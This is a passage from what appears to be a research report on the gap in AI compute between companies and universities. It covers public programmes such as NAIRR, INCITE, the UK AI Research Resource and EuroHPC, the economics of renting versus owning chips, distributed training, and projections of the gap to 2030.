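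Companies can also give researchers credits to spend on the company's models or machines. Credits remove the cost for researchers who get them, but the company chooses the recipients and can end the programme. A researcher who depends on credits may hesitate to publish results that would embarrass the donor.

Evaluators who work inside a company could study unreleased models and confidential records. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend outside audits and structured access, in which a company lets selected researchers study a model under agreed conditions. This is probably the most useful of the remedies for scrutinizing the largest models, because it doesn't require publishing the model or repeating the training run. Its value depends on whether evaluators can choose their own questions and publish unwelcome findings. Only a few people can do this work at each company, so they can't replace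 a field of independent researchers.

### Do small experiments show what works at large scale?

There is a good case that universities don't need frontier-scale machines to do important research. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students were at the University of Toronto when they produced the 2012 image recognition result. They joined Google the following year, after their method had begun to change the field. Allen and Taufer argue that academics have often responded to limited resources by developing ideas that others later scaled up.

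Small groups can also study how to use less compute. The AI Index reports that Olmo 3.1 Think achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This result came from better methods rather than a larger machine. The index credits only careful selection of the training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Ai2's own results showed a large gain from training the model to reason step by step.

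A university can test such methods only on much smaller models, so its results may not show whether they help at the frontier. With 16 H100s for 90 days, a Harvard researcher can do about 5 × 10^22 FLOP of training. Comparing ten versions of a method leaves 5 × 10^21 FLOP for each, and training Grok 4 took about 100,000 times that. Researchers can test a method at several model sizes and extrapolate the trend, but this becomes less reliable the further they extrapolate.

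Some methods carry over to larger models, as most of Ai2's did from its 7-billion-parameter models to Olmo 3. But that increase in size was modest, and the later stages of training still needed trials at full size.

Synthetic data, training text written by an AI model, is a less encouraging example. According to the AI Index, training only on synthetic data has worked well for small models and narrow tasks, but the gains haven't carried over to large general-purpose models. Mixing synthetic and real data can speed up large-scale training by five to ten times in some cases, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. A small study could therefore correctly show that synthetic data speeds up training but mislead researchers about how good a large model would be.

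Small experiments can also make a good method look bad. Neural networks were decades old by 2012, but they became dominant only when researchers had enough data and computing power to train large ones. A group that tested them on a small machine in the 1990s could reasonably have preferred another method.

These cases suggest a reasonable division of work, though they don't show how often small-scale results hold at larger scale. Small groups would try many ideas, and someone with a large machine would test the most promising ones. At present, that test usually happens only if a company is interested enough to run it, and the company may not publish the result. Ideas that would help the public but not a company's products are the most likely to go untested.

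### Paying for models as research tools

Researchers increasingly use AI models as research tools as well as studying them. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to find the GPU details in almost 14,000 papers, checking the results against 400 papers that people had read, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to sort the papers by topic. Hao and colleagues had a GPT-4o model read each of more than 6,000 papers ten times, over 60,000 readings in total, and took the most common answer for each paper.

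Neither study needed a large GPU cluster for this work, but both depended on models that had taken far more compute to train than most universities have. Chen and colleagues argue that the divide between researchers now also involves access to models, money to pay for them, and how much the providers disclose. Their own measure doesn't capture this, because a study that uses only paid models may report no GPUs.

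Paid access makes it much cheaper to start a project, since a small college can use the same model as Harvard, but the cost rises with use. A group with more money can repeat an experiment more often, try more models or choose the most capable one for every task. A group with its own chips can also keep running an open model at little extra cost. Most academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no budget for cloud computing, and many would probably find it just as hard to pay for heavy use of a commercial model.

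University overhead charges may add to the problem. Model access is normally a service, so under US grant rules it would usually incur overhead, as cloud time does, unless the university waives the charge.

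## How much of the gap can shared, rented and donated compute close?

The largest public awards let a research team do about as much computing as Harvard's Kempner cluster could do in three months. That is far more than most academics can do at their own institutions, but less than 1 percent of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. The table converts three kinds of award into training compute, assuming 40 percent utilization, and gives the lag for each, calculated the same way as for the clusters above.

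| Award | Size | H100-equivalents | FLOP | Lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway, maximum | 10,000 GPU-hours | 5 for three months | 1.4 × 10^22 | 7.9 years |
| UK AI open access, maximum | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 160 for a year | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.8 years |
| INCITE (US), top of the usual range | 2 million node-hours on Frontier | 340 for a year | 4.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 years |

A Harvard researcher limited to 16 chips for 90 days is 7.1 years behind. A large INCITE award, which few teams get, would cut that lag by almost three years.

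### The National AI Research Resource

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers a single place to apply for machines, data and software that other organizations provide. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and that NAIRR is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

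A full request to the NAIRR Pilot takes a three-page proposal, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). Applicants who need less can send a short description and get a capped start-up award within two weeks. Projects must involve AI, finish within 12 months and make their results open, and users must work through an eligible organization in the United States.

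Early in the pilot, the participating machines had a combined speed of about 3.77 exaFLOP/s, about as fast as 5,000 H100s, according to CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*. Nearly all of this must have come from Oak Ridge's Summit, a participating machine with a 16-bit peak of 3.46 exaFLOP/s. Oak Ridge shut Summit down in November 2024, so the pilot lost most of that capacity within its first year.

NAIRR users also got only a small share of these machines' compute. CSET puts the total allocation at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which the machines could perform in about ten days at full speed. All the early projects together had little more compute than Harvard's 808 fastest chips could provide in 90 days.

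The pilot has since reached many more people. The National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. These numbers show that many groups found the pilot useful, but not how many applicants it turned away or how much compute each project received.

In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its tasks include building one national portal, training users and coordinating the organizations that supply the machines (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will also work with a new NSF programme for state and regional AI hubs.

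GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the $35 million award excludes both research and infrastructure purchases, so none of it will buy chips. Even if the money could be spent on hardware, the whole sum would buy roughly one machine like Florida's HiPerGator AI. NAIRR's capacity will therefore depend on Horizon, other federal machines and whatever companies contribute.

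The cloud company Voltage Park says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it is giving the pilot one million H100-hours. That equals 114 chips running for a year, worth about $2 million at $2 an hour. It is a large gift for a few dozen small projects, but Switzerland's first Apertus model alone used six times as much.

Relying on donors makes NAIRR's capacity hard to plan, because a company may withdraw when its own customers want the chips. Publicly owned capacity can disappear too, as the loss of Summit shows. But NAIRR has many partners, so no single withdrawal would end the programme. Researchers also apply to NAIRR rather than directly to the company, which puts some distance between the donor and the research.

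### Time on the Department of Energy's machines

INCITE is the Department of Energy's main competition for time on Frontier and Aurora, and researchers anywhere in the world can apply. Scientists in each field review the proposals, and staff at the computing centres check whether the team's software is ready for the machine. The process takes about four months.

The official success rates are much higher than the 23 and 9 percent in the survey by Shu and colleagues:

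| Award year | Proposals | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 108 | 75 | 69% |
| 2026 | 143 | 75 | 52% |

The 2024 figures come from HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*, and the 2026 figures come from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026). The announcement for 2025 (INCITE, 2025) has a dash in place of the number of proposals.

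Both success rates in the survey, 23 percent and 9 percent, are unlikely given its other numbers. Shu and colleagues refer to a 2024 call with 81 awards, which would imply about 350 proposals at the higher rate and 900 at the lower. They also say that the call granted 7.4 billion node-hours. A node is one server, and each of Frontier's has four AI chips. Frontier has fewer than 10,000 nodes, so it would need almost 90 years to supply that much time.

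INCITE applicants for 2026 asked for 141 million node-hours. The programme allocates 60 percent of the available time on Frontier and Aurora, or at most about 105 million node-hours a year. It could therefore grant about three quarters of the time requested, or somewhat less after maintenance.

These are good odds, but probably only for teams that already know how to use such machines. Most INCITE projects run large scientific simulations. Frontier has AMD chips and Aurora has Intel chips, so a group whose software runs on four Nvidia GPUs would first have to adapt it. The group would then have to show that the software works across hundreds of servers. Many AI researchers who could use the time may never apply.

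Some AI projects win large INCITE awards. For 2026, a University of Michigan team received one million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for materials, and a University of Chicago team received 550,000 to design proteins from written prompts. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* puts the usual award at 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. INCITE reserves one tenth of the time for people within ten years of their doctorate, and 14 of them won awards for 2026.

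A second competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, favours the Department of Energy's priorities. In July 2025 the department awarded 56 projects over 38 million node-hours, an average of about 680,000 each (Department of Energy, 2025). The programme gets 30 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora, according to Shu and colleagues.

Even with simpler applications and a better chance of getting time on shared machines, academics wouldn't have as much compute as companies. The whole Frontier supercomputer is equivalent to about 14,000 H100s, or 2 percent of the compute Meta had at its Prometheus site in May 2026.

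### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK built its AI Research Resource around two machines. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 AI chips in Isambard-AI at Bristol and 1,024 in Dawn at Cambridge. Researchers can apply through several routes, depending mainly on how much computing time they need.

The Gateway route, for new users and small tests, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months. That is enough to run about five chips continuously, roughly the number a typical academic already has. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* shows that Zenith, a newer machine, has replaced Dawn on this route. Small companies can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours through a separate route, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

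Larger projects compete for compute. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project, from a total of 8 million. That is enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest, and is about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

Applicants each review up to five of one another's proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline is rejected. Officials sort the proposals into three tiers. They serve the top tier first and use a partial lottery when there isn't enough computing time for all the proposals of similar quality. Winners get no money for staff, and the government can pause their access if an urgent national project needs the machine.

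*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a government-commissioned evaluation of the programme's first phase was favourable. The consultants London Economics found that 43 universities had run 414 projects and that capacity had been sufficient. About two fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. These answers came only from people who had got access, so they can't show what rejected applicants would have achieved with it or what the users would have done without it.

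The evaluation warns that new allocations, particularly to start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund, are beginning to strain the system. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that Isambard-AI had about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users after one year. The system has about 1.4 chips per user, though few users will be running jobs at any one time.

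### Does the public get value for money?

Most of the hardware budget for shared machines goes to a few large technology companies. According to Salmon, the first stage of the UK programme invested £250 million and focused on Isambard-AI and Dawn. One objection to such schemes is that they subsidize the chipmakers and cloud companies whose lead they are supposed to reduce.

Governments usually argue that the research is worth more than the machines cost. A companion report to the UK evaluation estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI compute. The University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent* reports a return of £8.30 per £1 for ARCHER2, an older national supercomputer. ARCHER2 cost £100 million, and the estimated £4.2 billion of benefits also depended on £400 million of research grants.

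Such estimates suggest that research computing is worth paying for, but they come from organizations with an interest in the result, and it is hard to know which discoveries would have happened without the machine. They also don't show whether the suppliers charged too much. But a university that buys its own cluster or rents chips pays mostly the same companies, often at higher prices, so abandoning the shared schemes wouldn't stop public money from going to those suppliers.

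A related objection is that the machines become outdated quickly. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Both machines are as fast as they were, and a biologist who needs eight chips can still use either. The fall in rank matters more to a team that doesn't want to fall further behind company models, because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. Buying a smaller machine every two years, instead of one large machine every five or six, would keep part of the capacity current.

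### How fast is UK demand growing?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* promised in July 2025 to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Over five years, that is growth of:

20^(1/5) − 1 = 0.82

The UK's target is 420 "AI exaflops", of which 22 are in place, according to *UK public-sector AI compute*. That unit counts each H100 at its doubled 8-bit speed of about 4 petaFLOP/s, so the target is about 106,000 H100-equivalents. xAI's Colossus was nearly that large in September 2024, about six years before the UK would reach its target. Meeting the target would require growth of 82 percent a year, which is much faster than the growth of the leading US national machine and slightly faster than the 78 percent that Shu and colleagues gave for companies.

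Forecasts of demand differ greatly, so whether this would keep up depends on which one is used. When it launched the roadmap, the UK government expected demand to rise 5.7-fold by 2035, or 19 percent a year. In 2026 a government-commissioned report by the consultancy Technopolis forecast a rise from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. If the starting point is 2026, demand would roughly double every year.

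| Growth in demand | Shared capacity relative to demand after five years of 82% growth |
|---|---|
| 19% a year (2025 forecast) | 8.4 times today's level |
| 100% a year (2026 forecast) | 0.6 times today's level |

The newer forecast's figures are hard to believe. Using 33 billion H100-hours a year takes about 3.8 million H100s running day and night, nearly a fifth of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Salmon reports that national programmes meet about 15 percent of UK demand, which would require more than 500,000 H100s, but the two original machines have about 1 percent of that.

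The 15 percent figure may cover a narrower kind of demand than the 33 billion hours, and it comes from a survey that probably over-represented users of national machines. The forecast is reasonable evidence that officials now expect much faster growth than they did in 2025, but I wouldn't use it to decide how many chips to buy.

Canada is a rare example of supply catching up with demand. Its national service roughly tripled its CPU capacity for 2025, and the share of requested time it granted rose from 43 to 84 percent, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025). Requests grew by only 10 percent. This shows that a shortage of computing can ease, but demand for CPUs had been fairly stable for years, unlike demand for AI chips. Researchers may also need more than a year to plan larger projects, so requests could still rise.

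Australia is more typical. In one round of its national merit scheme, researchers requested nearly three times the supercomputer time available (the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*). Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that academics there are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work.

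### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, buys supercomputers and shares time on them among researchers and companies. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", which offer access to an AI machine, training and technical help. Some of these sites are upgrading existing supercomputers.

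Companies can apply to the AI factories for up to 5,000 GPU-hours to try a machine, up to 50,000 through a faster procedure, or more through a full review. Scientists apply through separate calls. The smallest award would run two GPUs for three months, which is useful for learning but too little for most serious training.

The European Commission's plan for "gigafactories" is much more ambitious. In 2025 it proposed up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. If all five used chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, together they would have over a million H100-equivalents, enough to train a model of Grok 4's size in about two weeks. In May 2026, Meta's Prometheus data center alone had 760,000 H100-equivalents.

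Academics may get only a small part of the gigafactories' compute. The plan depends on private investors for much of the money, and they will want paying customers. The gigafactories could therefore narrow the gap between European and American companies while doing little for universities, unless the contracts reserve time for research.

### Is it cheaper to rent or to own?

Renting is the most flexible way to get compute, because a university pays only for the hours it uses and doesn't need a machine room. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in late 2025. If the rise in rental prices of about 30 percent in early 2026 applied to that price, an H100 would now cost about $2.60 an hour.

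The cost of owning chips depends mostly on how busy they are. The table takes the prices per H100-equivalent that Texas A&M and Florida paid for their clusters, spreads them over five years (43,800 hours), and adds an assumed 30 cents an hour for power, cooling and staff.

| | At Texas A&M's price ($59,000) | At Florida's price ($28,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour used, 95% utilization | $1.73 | $0.99 |
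| Cost per hour used, 50% utilization | $3.29 | $1.88 |
| Utilization at which owning matches renting at $2.60 | 63% | 36% |

Owning is clearly cheaper for a large shared cluster that is almost always full, while renting is cheaper for a small group that trains a model twice a year. Owning could lose its advantage if rental prices fall, as they should when newer chips arrive. At an average rental price of $1.50 over the five years, Florida's machine would have to be busy 63 percent of the time to cost no more than renting, and Texas A&M's would cost more than renting even if it were always busy.

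A $100,000 grant rents about 38,000 H100-hours at $2.60 each, enough to run 18 chips for three months. If the university charges overhead at Washington's full rate, the researcher gets 24,500 hours. Either amount would help the typical academic with four older GPUs, but the money is gone after three months, while a purchased server would still be working.

Researchers compare rental prices with what their own university charges, which may be far below the true cost. According to Shu and colleagues, a Florida researcher can use one GPU for a year for $260, or 3 cents an hour. At that price, almost nobody would rent from a company unless the queue was very long or the job was too large.

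Governments can also rent compute for researchers. The UK plans to buy cloud time to supplement its own machines, according to techUK. Renting could cover sudden peaks in demand and avoids leaving the government with old hardware, but the capacity ends with the contract.

### Company credits and gifts

Google lends researchers its own chips through the TPU Research Cloud. Shu and colleagues describe a shared pool of over 1,000 TPU devices, which academic and nonprofit researchers can use for free if they agree to publish their findings. The pool contains older generations, and the newest, the TPU v4, is a little over a quarter as fast as an H100. If each device is one chip, 1,000 of them would equal at most about 280 H100s.

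Amazon's offer is much larger. In late 2024 the company announced a research cluster of 40,000 of its Trainium chips for university laboratories and other researchers. Depending on how many are the newer, faster generation, the cluster would provide about 6,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure is almost three times Horizon's capacity. Amazon can assign parts of the cluster to different users, so the announced size doesn't show how much academics get.

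Both companies also benefit, because researchers who accept the chips have to make their software work on them, and may later recommend them or pay to use more. This can be a fair exchange, since researchers get computing time they couldn't otherwise afford and the companies' requirement to publish suits academics. But moving to another kind of chip takes work, so a group can become dependent on one supplier even if its credits were free.

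A few donations as large as Google's gift of TPU time to the Marin project can support excellent work, but supporting a whole field would require companies to give far more than they do now. Donors may also reassign their chips the next year, so a laboratory can't plan a five-year research programme around them.

### Sharing buildings and idle machines

Universities can share costs without waiting for a national scheme. Five Massachusetts institutions opened a joint computing centre in 2012, and Yale joined in 2024. Each has its own section of the building, but others can use some servers when their owners don't need them. Shu and colleagues put the investment at $165 million, from state, federal and university money. The centre plans to add GPU clusters in 2025, 2027 and 2028, so its newest chips should remain no more than a few years old.

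The University of Kentucky's *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* describes a new computing consortium of Kentucky and 14 other regional universities. Pooling chips mainly lets members run larger jobs. If 15 universities each pay for 50 chips in one machine, each still gets 50 on average, but any member can occasionally use all 750. A joint project can also attract money its members might not have raised separately, as New York's Empire AI shows.

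Members also have to agree on who gets priority and where to put the machine. Sharing works best when members need the machine at different times, and helps much less if all 15 universities want it in the weeks before the same conference deadline.

Lending out idle machines costs less but yields little. Shu and colleagues describe AggieGrid, which pooled more than 600 desktops in student laboratories. It contributed nearly a million core-hours a year, equivalent to about 114 processor cores running continuously, or less than a fifth of a core per desktop. They also cite a cost of 1.2 cents per core-hour for overflow work that universities sent to Amazon's cloud. At that price, AggieGrid's yearly output was worth about $12,000.

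Idle GPUs are much more useful than idle desktops, but they are available only at unpredictable times. They suit short, independent jobs that can stop and restart, such as testing a finished model on thousands of questions. They are less suited to training one large model, which requires all the chips to stay synchronized.

### Can distant computers train one model?

In ordinary training, the chips combine their adjustments to the parameters after every batch. For a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that means exchanging about 64 gigabytes, which takes 8.5 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit a second. If calculating a batch takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle 98 percent of the time.

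One solution is to let each site train separately for many batches and then average the results. With 100 batches between exchanges, the chips in this example would work about two thirds of the time. The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens at sites on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, only slightly above what one Kempner user could do in 90 days.

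INTELLECT-2, from 2025, avoided more of the communication between distant machines by using them for a different kind of training, reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many problems, a program scores its answers, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers takes much of the compute, and separate machines can do it without exchanging data with one another.

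The process had four steps:

1. A central group of machines sent out the latest parameters of the 32-billion-parameter model.
2. Volunteers' machines used them to answer mathematics and programming problems.
3. A checking system tested whether the answers really came from the right model, because anyone could join and might cheat.
4. The central machines trained on the accepted answers, while the volunteers kept working with slightly old parameters.

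The volunteers returned only text and some data for the checks, far less data than the model's parameters. Shu and colleagues point out that the work could continue when machines dropped out, which makes the method attractive for campuses with mixed GPUs. The finished model was only slightly better than the one Prime Intellect started from, so the run was stronger evidence that the system worked than that it produced better models.

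This method still needs a company or laboratory to train the original model, and each site must hold a complete copy. At 16 bits per parameter, that copy takes up 64 gigabytes, which would just fit on one H100, or on the four gaming GPUs of the liberal arts college mentioned earlier, with some room for the calculations.

Sites that do the training themselves need far more memory, because a common setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 512 gigabytes, or at least seven H100s per site, and a trillion-parameter model needs 16,000 gigabytes, or at least 200 H100s per site. Engineers can split a model across chips within one cluster, but the parts exchange data many times for every batch, which is impractical over slow links between campuses. Universities with only a few GPUs each therefore can't combine them to train a very large model from scratch.

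Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger model that it trained with reinforcement learning on 512 H200s. This suggests that a single cluster is easier when a team can get one, though one company's choice doesn't show that the distributed method failed.

Shu and colleagues note that many universities block unexpected traffic to and from their clusters, and that medical and other protected data can't go to a volunteer's computer. Even a perfect sharing system would have limited capacity. If US universities together have about 48,000 H100-equivalents, the rough guess used earlier, and half are idle at any time, the pool would be about 3 percent the size of Meta's Prometheus.

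## How wide will the gap be by 2030?

The gap between company and university compute will probably be several times wider in 2030 than it was in 2025. Estimates based on published growth rates range from sixfold to sixtyfold widening, but the largest combines rates that measure different things. How much the gap widens depends mostly on how long companies can keep raising their spending.

### Three projections

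The change in the ratio depends only on the two growth factors and the number of years:

change in ratio = (company growth factor ÷ university growth factor)^years

| Source of the rates | Company | University or public | Change in ratio over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.78× | 1.178× (universities) | 7.9× |
| Epoch AI | 2.7× | 1.9× (governments and universities) | 5.8× |
| Epoch AI for companies, survey for universities | 2.7× | 1.178× | 63× |

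None of these describes the gap between companies and campuses well, because Shu and colleagues don't publish their data and the public group that Pilz and colleagues tracked is mostly national machines.

The 63-fold figure is the least reliable. Its company growth rate is for the leading AI machines at 16-bit precision, while its university growth rate seems to come mainly from 64-bit scores and includes many machines without AI chips. The company rate therefore reflects all the progress in AI chips and the university rate almost none of it, although universities buy the same chips.

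If the survey's company rate is instead combined with Epoch AI's public rate, the ratio would fall by 28 percent in five years. The choice of measure alone can therefore change the projection from a 63-fold widening to a narrowing.

Even rates from a single dataset leave a wide range. The ratio could grow anywhere from 1.9-fold to 20-fold if we use the ends of the 90 percent intervals for Epoch AI's two growth rates. Both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, but a five-year projection can't be much more precise than "several times".

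A fairer comparison for universities uses Epoch AI's sales and price data for both sides. Based on these data, the AI chip market grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute of a university with a constant budget grows 49 percent a year. At those rates, the ratio of company to university compute would grow 13-fold in five years. If the five largest companies had about 300 times as much compute as all US universities at the end of 2025, which is a rough guess, they would have about 4,000 times as much at the end of 2030.

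### How fast does the lag grow?

The lag, in years, grows more predictably than the ratio. If university compute grows by a factor *u* each year and the largest training runs by a factor *f*, the ratio between them grows by *f* ÷ *u*. Dividing the logarithm of that by ln *f* converts it into years:

yearly change in lag = 1 − ln(*u*) ÷ ln(*f*)

Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 4.2-fold a year for the largest runs between 2018 and 2024. With the survey's university rate, each calendar year adds:

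1 − ln(1.178) ÷ ln(4.2) = 0.89 years

The table also uses fivefold growth, the basis for the lags calculated earlier. The last column starts from the 4.7-year lag of Harvard's Kempner cluster in December 2026.

| Yearly growth of university compute | Added lag per year, runs growing 4.2× | Added lag per year, runs growing 5× | Kempner's lag in December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 years | 1.00 years | 8.7 years |
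| 17.8% (survey) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 8.3 |
| 49% (constant budget) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 7.7 |
| 90% (Epoch AI's public rate) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 7.1 |
| 150% (AI chip market) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 6.4 |

Growing at 17.8 percent a year, the Kempner cluster would nearly double in four years. It could then handle the largest training runs of about September 2022 instead of those of April 2022, an advance of about five months.

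A slowdown at the frontier wouldn't help for a long time. The lag depends on when the largest runs were the size a university can manage now. For Kempner that was 2022, when the largest runs were growing quickly. If they stopped growing tomorrow, the ratio would start to narrow at once, but the cluster would still have years of past growth to match.

### How did an earlier forecast do?

In 2025 Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to 2030. They expected the leading machine to have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and 20 million in June 2030. Satellite images and company filings now allow a check of the 2026 figure. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI's second Memphis site was the largest in mid-June, with more than twice the forecast compute:

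| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2, 15 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1,112,000 |
| AI chips | 300,000 | About 440,000 |
| Power | 600 megawatts | 946 megawatts, excluding cooling |
| Cost | $14 billion for hardware | $35.8 billion for the site |

Colossus 2 had about 50 percent more chips than forecast, and each chip was about 50 percent faster than forecast. The forecast used 16-bit speeds and the estimate for Colossus 2 uses 8-bit speeds, but this makes little difference because the advantage of Nvidia's Blackwell chips over the H100 is about the same at either precision.

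The forecast's accuracy depends more on whether the whole site counts as one machine. xAI built Colossus 2 in phases, and three companies use it. The largest phase, completed by June, added at least 220,000 chips, or about 556,000 H100-equivalents. If that phase is the largest single machine, the forecast was only about 10 percent too low.

The forecast used the combined trend for company and public machines, and Pilz and colleagues warned that the company trend alone would give higher numbers. The record for a whole site grew almost fourfold a year from the first Colossus in March 2025 to Colossus 2 in June 2026, faster than even the company trend.

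Estimates of the sites also change. In late November, Epoch AI raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, according to its *AI data centers updates*. That makes it the largest site by both measures, ahead of New Carlisle. Epoch AI listed the change as a revision rather than new construction, so some of the extra chips may already have been there in June. It also put Meta's Prometheus at only 536,000 H100-equivalents until 30 November, when the site grew to 770,000, so its earlier estimate of 760,000 for May was probably too high.

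The forecast for 2030 now looks less extreme. Growing from 1.475 million to 20 million H100-equivalents by June 2030 would require a 2.1-fold increase each year, which is slower than the recent pace. But growth is unlikely to be smooth. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend as sites in Iowa and Louisiana open. Anyone who measures the gap in mid-2027 may therefore wrongly conclude that it has stopped widening.

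### Power and chips

Pilz and colleagues thought power was the most likely limit on a single machine. The machine they forecast for 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of those planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts for its computers in 2028.

The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 130 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the record passes from Colossus 2 today to Fairwater in spring 2028, it would grow only about 50 percent a year. Companies may still announce larger sites, but they have little time to build them by then.

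More efficient chips could make up much of the difference. Epoch AI now expects a Google site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to provide 2.5 million H100-equivalents with 582 megawatts, 3.6 times as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2. At that efficiency, 20 million H100-equivalents would need 4.7 gigawatts, about twice the power of the largest planned site. The compute projection for Cedar Rapids is very uncertain, since a single revision in December nearly quadrupled it.

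Companies can also work around a slow grid connection. xAI put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained models across several sites, so a limit on one site's power might slow the growth of the largest machine without slowing the growth of a company's total compute.

Chip supply is a looser limit on the largest machine. Pilz and colleagues estimated that factories would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so a machine with 2 million chips would use between 1 and 27 percent of them. A shortage would affect total compute more, because every company is buying at once. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still describes demand as exceeding supply in November 2026, although Broadcom's TPU shipments had just risen by about 65 percent in a quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips. A shortage might not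 narrow the gap, because suppliers tend to serve their largest customers first.

### How long will investors pay?

The 13-fold projection assumes that spending on AI chips rises by 68 percent a year, but money will probably limit that growth before 2030. Four more years of growth at 70 percent would take AI capital spending from about $1 trillion a year to about $8.4 trillion, or roughly 8 percent of today's world output. Companies could afford that only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

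In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the five largest buyers was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, use savings or raise money from investors to keep expanding. Computing infrastructure had also doubled its share of US economic output, to 1.4 percent.

Investors haven't lost patience yet. An August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing about threefold.

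Those two companies can grow faster than the world's total compute only until they use most of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples, so they use about 80 percent within five years. After that, the largest developers could grow only as fast as chip production, so the compute used in training runs might grow more slowly even while total spending kept rising.

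The earlier model of university purchases, applied to both sides, can show what a spending slowdown would do to the gap. Universities keep their budgets constant, while company purchases grow 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2026 and then follow one of four paths:

| Company spending after 2026 | Change in company-to-university ratio by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Rises 68% a year | 7.9× |
| Rises 30% a year | 3.4× |
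| Stays flat | 1.6× |
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | 0.86× |

The gap would keep widening for four years even if companies stopped raising their spending now. Their older purchases were much smaller than their recent ones, so their total compute would keep growing quickly as new chips replaced old ones. Only a large fall in spending would narrow the gap by 2030. Growth of 68 percent a year for four more years would widen the gap about eightfold, but that seems unlikely. A two- to fivefold widening is more plausible, though this is a judgement about investors and could easily be wrong.

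### Public budgets

Changes in university budgets have a smaller effect in the model. If universities cut spending on chips by 10 percent a year from 2027, they would have about a quarter less compute in 2030 than with constant budgets. The company-to-university ratio would be about a third higher in every row of the table.

National machines would need far more money to keep growing as fast as they have. If they grew 1.9-fold a year from El Capitan in late 2024, a machine in late 2030 would have about 2 million H100-equivalents. Argonne's planned Solstice would have a little over a tenth of that.

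Such a machine would cost about $13 billion, based on the cost of Colossus 2 adjusted for better chips. With a discount like the one El Capitan seems to have received, it might cost about $5 billion, still roughly nine times the cost of El Capitan. Public machines will therefore probably grow more slowly than 90 percent a year unless companies pay for much of the hardware. If so, the 5.8-fold projection is too low for the public sector as a whole, as long as company machines keep growing at their past rate.

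### What would it cost to keep up?

To hold the ratio steady, universities would have to match the growth of company compute. The table extends the earlier calculation for a university that now spends $5 million a year:

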